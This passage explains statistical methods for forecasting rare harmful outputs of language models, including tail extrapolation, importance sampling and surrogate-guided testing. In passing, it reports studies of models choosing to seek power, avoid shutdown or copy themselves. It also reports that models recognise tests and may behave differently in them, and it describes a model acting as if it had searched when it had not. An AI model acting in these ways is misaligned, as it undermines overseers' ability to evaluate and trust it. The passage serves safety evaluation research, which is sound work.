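for large n. The right-hand side, known as the Gumbel distribution, doesn't contain n. A larger sample therefore shifts the distribution of the maximum upwards without changing its shape, and each tenfold increase in n adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the typical maximum. This is why we can extrapolate from 1,000 values to the largest of 100,000.

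Many other distributions behave similarly. The theory's central theorem is that if the distribution of the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a fixed shape as n grows, that shape must be one of three. The Gumbel applies to tails that thin out roughly exponentially or faster, such as the normal distribution's. The Fréchet applies to heavier tails, and the Weibull to many quantities with a hard upper limit. The theorem doesn't specify how large a sample must be before the limiting shape is a good approximation, and assuming the wrong shape can make a long extrapolation badly wrong.

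### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply this theory to language models. A query that has produced only harmless answers may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one, and that chance plays the role of the flood height. Their method has five steps:

1. Take m random queries and estimate, for each, the probability p that the model's answer shows the behaviour.
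2. Convert each p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which has no upper or lower limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries scoring at least ψ) = aψ + b.
4. For a deployment of n queries, find the score that one query in n should reach, ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a.
5. Convert it back into a probability, p_n = exp(−exp(−ψ_n)).

A Gumbel-type tail implies the straight line in the third step. Jones and colleagues have no proof that the scores have such a tail. They argue for it by analogy with the scaling laws of model training and rely mainly on how well the forecasts work.

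Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 queries has a p of 1% and the tenth riskiest has a p of 0.1%. The values of −ln p are 4.6 and 6.9, so making a query ten times rarer multiplies −ln p by 2/3. If the same factor holds for rarer queries, the riskiest of 10,000 should have a p of about 4.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 13%. The team should therefore expect a much riskier query in use than any in the evaluation.

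The same line gives the share of queries above any chosen risk. It also helps estimate the chance of at least one bad answer when each query gets one answer. If p is a query's risk of a bad answer, this chance is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all queries. It can be high even if every p is low. For example, it is 63% for 100,000 queries that each have a risk of 1 in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of behaviour. The first was giving dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 computer-generated queries for each. For the second, they used 107 multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself, under about 100,000 different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries, mostly for deployments of 10,000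 to 90,000 queries. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: risk of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
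| Dangerous information: chance of at least one bad answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Undesirable choices: risk of the worst prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Undesirable choices: share of prompts above a threshold | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The baseline is much worse because it extrapolates from typical queries, which contain little information about the tail. For the risk that the worst query would elicit dangerous information, the baseline's estimate was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

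An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the number of evaluated queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the error from 2.0 to 1.3. Much of the error also comes from chance in which evaluation set is drawn. When they averaged the threshold forecasts from many random evaluation sets, the error halved, but a team normally has only one such set.

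For dangerous information, the forecasts for the worst query and for at least one bad answer use the probability that the model produces one fixed sentence. The threshold forecasts use the probability of a key term in that sentence, given the words before it. Both probabilities come directly from the model's token probabilities. Because a model could give the same information in other words, Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they sampled 100 or 500 answers to each query and counted those that contained a key term. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst evaluated query was also the worst in deployment gave an average error of 0.47, or a factor of three. But sampling 1,000 queries 100 times each takes as many answers as asking 100,000 different queries once, so repeated sampling saves little over a large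 direct test.

The deployments in the study were at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries. With an evaluation of 1,000 queries, that would mean extrapolating from ten points to a deployment about a million times larger, and nobody has checked an extrapolation that long.

### Importance sampling

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples needed for the first step. They sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but 74% of them at least once in 10,000 samples. Many requests therefore have a small but nonzero risk of a harmful answer, and measuring that risk by brute force takes thousands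 of samples per request.

Importance sampling draws the answers from a different distribution, in which the rare event is common, and then corrects for the change. Angell and colleagues use an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. If P(x) is the original model's probability of answer x, Q(x) is the altered model's, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

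(1/k) Σ h(x_i) P(x_i)/Q(x_i)

Suppose the original model answers harmfully once in 10,000 attempts and the altered one does so 20% of the time. If every harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely under the altered model, each gets a weight of 1/2,000, or 0.0005. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 100 will be harmful, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or 1 in 10,000. Its standard error is about 9% of the rate. With 500 answers from the original model, we would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Matching that 9% error would take 1.25 million answers from the original model.

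Real savings are smaller because the weights vary. If the altered model rarely gives a kind of harmful answer that the original gives, most estimates will be too low, and an occasional one will be far too high. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by blending the two models. Their estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for risks of about 1 in 10,000. They left out requests for which brute force found no harmful answer, so the comparison doesn't test much lower risks. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, too low for any direct test to confirm. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which outside evaluators don't have for most leading models.

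### From single queries to the worst case

Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. These small changes often shifted the risk by several orders of magnitude, so the risk for one wording is a poor predictor of the risk for another.

They then used the risks of some queries to forecast the worst case among others. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

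1 − F(τ)^n

For example, if 0.1% of queries have a risk above 10%, the chance that 1,000 new queries include at least one of them is 63%. Angell and colleagues put a random 30% of the 7,725 rewrites in an evaluation set and forecast the worst case among the other 70%. The forecasts agreed well with the actual risks.

Because the split was random, nearly every request had rewrites on both sides, so the test covers new wordings of known requests. A fair test on new requests would keep all 25 rewrites of each request on the same side of the split.

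The forecast also takes F directly from the evaluated queries, without fitting a tail. If none of them exceeds τ, the forecast is zero for any number of new queries. But by the 3/n rule, even if none of about 2,300 evaluated queries exceeds τ, up to 0.13% of all queries could still do so. The chance of at least one in the next 1,000 could then be as high as 73%. The line fitted by Jones and colleagues would give a forecast above zero here, but it requires an assumption about the tail.

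### Whether the sample reaches the tail

A line through the ten riskiest queries forecasts rarer queries correctly only if they continue the same pattern. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to a type with a 50% risk. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of missing that type, in which case the line describes only the ordinary queries. A team can fit the line to 100 of its 1,000 queries and check the forecast against the other 900. This may expose a bad fit, but it won't reveal a type that the whole sample missed.

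*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour in stages. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, generates more prompts that are at least as severe, and repeats. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage by the share of failures in the final set gives the overall probability. For example, if the method keeps the top 10% three times and 20% of the final set are failures, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.02%. The study needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long outputs. The method requires a graded measure of severity, because a pass-or-fail score can't rank prompts that don't cause a failure.

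### Whether the test queries resemble real ones

A failure rate is specific to a particular set of queries. Eshra and colleagues build their prompts from random numbers and a fixed vocabulary, which allows a fair comparison between models, but they warn against treating the results as failure rates in real use. Jones and colleagues drew their evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, so they didn't test whether a rate measured on one kind of query holds for another.

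Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release by having it write the next response in recent ChatGPT conversations. They then compared the forecast rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the actual rates. Across three releases, the average forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.75. When they used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead, the factor was 2.44.

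The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a behaviour in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, such as how tools behave, and estimate that without these differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Overall, the simulation was about as accurate as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was better mainly for behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

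Models can also recognise tests and may behave differently in them. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of ordinary evaluation transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It labelled simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones. Finding no failures on an obvious safety test is therefore weaker evidence than the 3/n rule suggests.

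### False alarms from the grader

Suppose one in 100,000 of a model's answers is harmful, and a grader wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers. A million answers will then produce about ten true flags and 1,000 false ones, and the measured rate will be about 100 times too high. The grader's false-alarm rate has to be well below the rate of the behaviour, or someone has to check the flagged answers by hand. Checking flags doesn't reveal harmful answers that the grader missed, so the team should also read a random sample of the unflagged answers.

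Taking many samples per query makes this worse. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, about 63% of perfectly safe queries would get at least one flag in 10,000 samples. Some of the 74% that Angell and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B could therefore be grader error. Most of it probably isn't, because the same grader flagged only 17.9% of queries for Olmo-3-7B. If false alarms were equally common for every query and model, their rate could be at most about 1 in 50,000.

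Importance sampling is especially sensitive to false alarms. In the example above, a harmful answer has a weight of 0.0005, but a harmless one has a weight of about 1.25, because the original model gives harmless answers more often than the altered one does. One false alarm among the 500 answers would add 0.25 percentage points (1.25/500) to an estimate that should be 0.01%.

### Combining a surrogate with random tests

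Importance sampling also works for choosing which items to run. Kim and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems, each with about 100,000 versions that differ only in their names and numbers. Every problem has a known answer, which avoids most grading errors. The failures were highly concentrated. On one problem, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, involved the fraction 2/7. Their method learns which values lead to failures, samples versions with those values more often and weights the results to estimate the overall failure rate.

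In the best case, this took 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. Most reductions were less than tenfold, and there was almost no reduction where failures were spread widely.

A surrogate fitted to earlier models could choose the first items to test, giving priority to items that several source models failed, topics where its residuals were large, and items with a high predicted risk. Its mistakes would make testing less efficient but wouldn't bias the estimated rate, as long as every item has some chance of being selected.

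Suppose a model answers 20 of 10,000 items harmfully, and the surrogate flags 100 items that include 15 of those 20. If the team runs 400 random items, it has a 44% chance of finding no harmful answers. If it runs the 100 flagged items and 300 random ones from the rest, it finds at least 15, and the random tests give it a chance of finding some of the other 5.

The 300 random tests will probably miss the other five failures. But a clean result limits the failure rate among the 9,900 unflagged items to about 1%, so the team can report 15 known failures and at most about 100 more. If there were 500 more, the random tests would find about 15 of them. A team that ran only the flagged items would report 15 failures whether there were five more or 500. The 3/n rule requires a random sample, so it doesn't apply to a clean result on items that a surrogate or an adversarial search selected. AIPW also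 relies on random probes to correct a surrogate's average.

The random share also limits the weights. If a fraction λ of the tests is uniformly random, no failure can have a weight above 1/λ, so with 10% random tests no single result counts more than ten times. Kim and colleagues tried shares of 10%, 30% and 50%. The largest saving fell from 156-fold to 83-fold at 50%, but most of the others changed little, so a team can usually make half its tests random and keep most of the saving.
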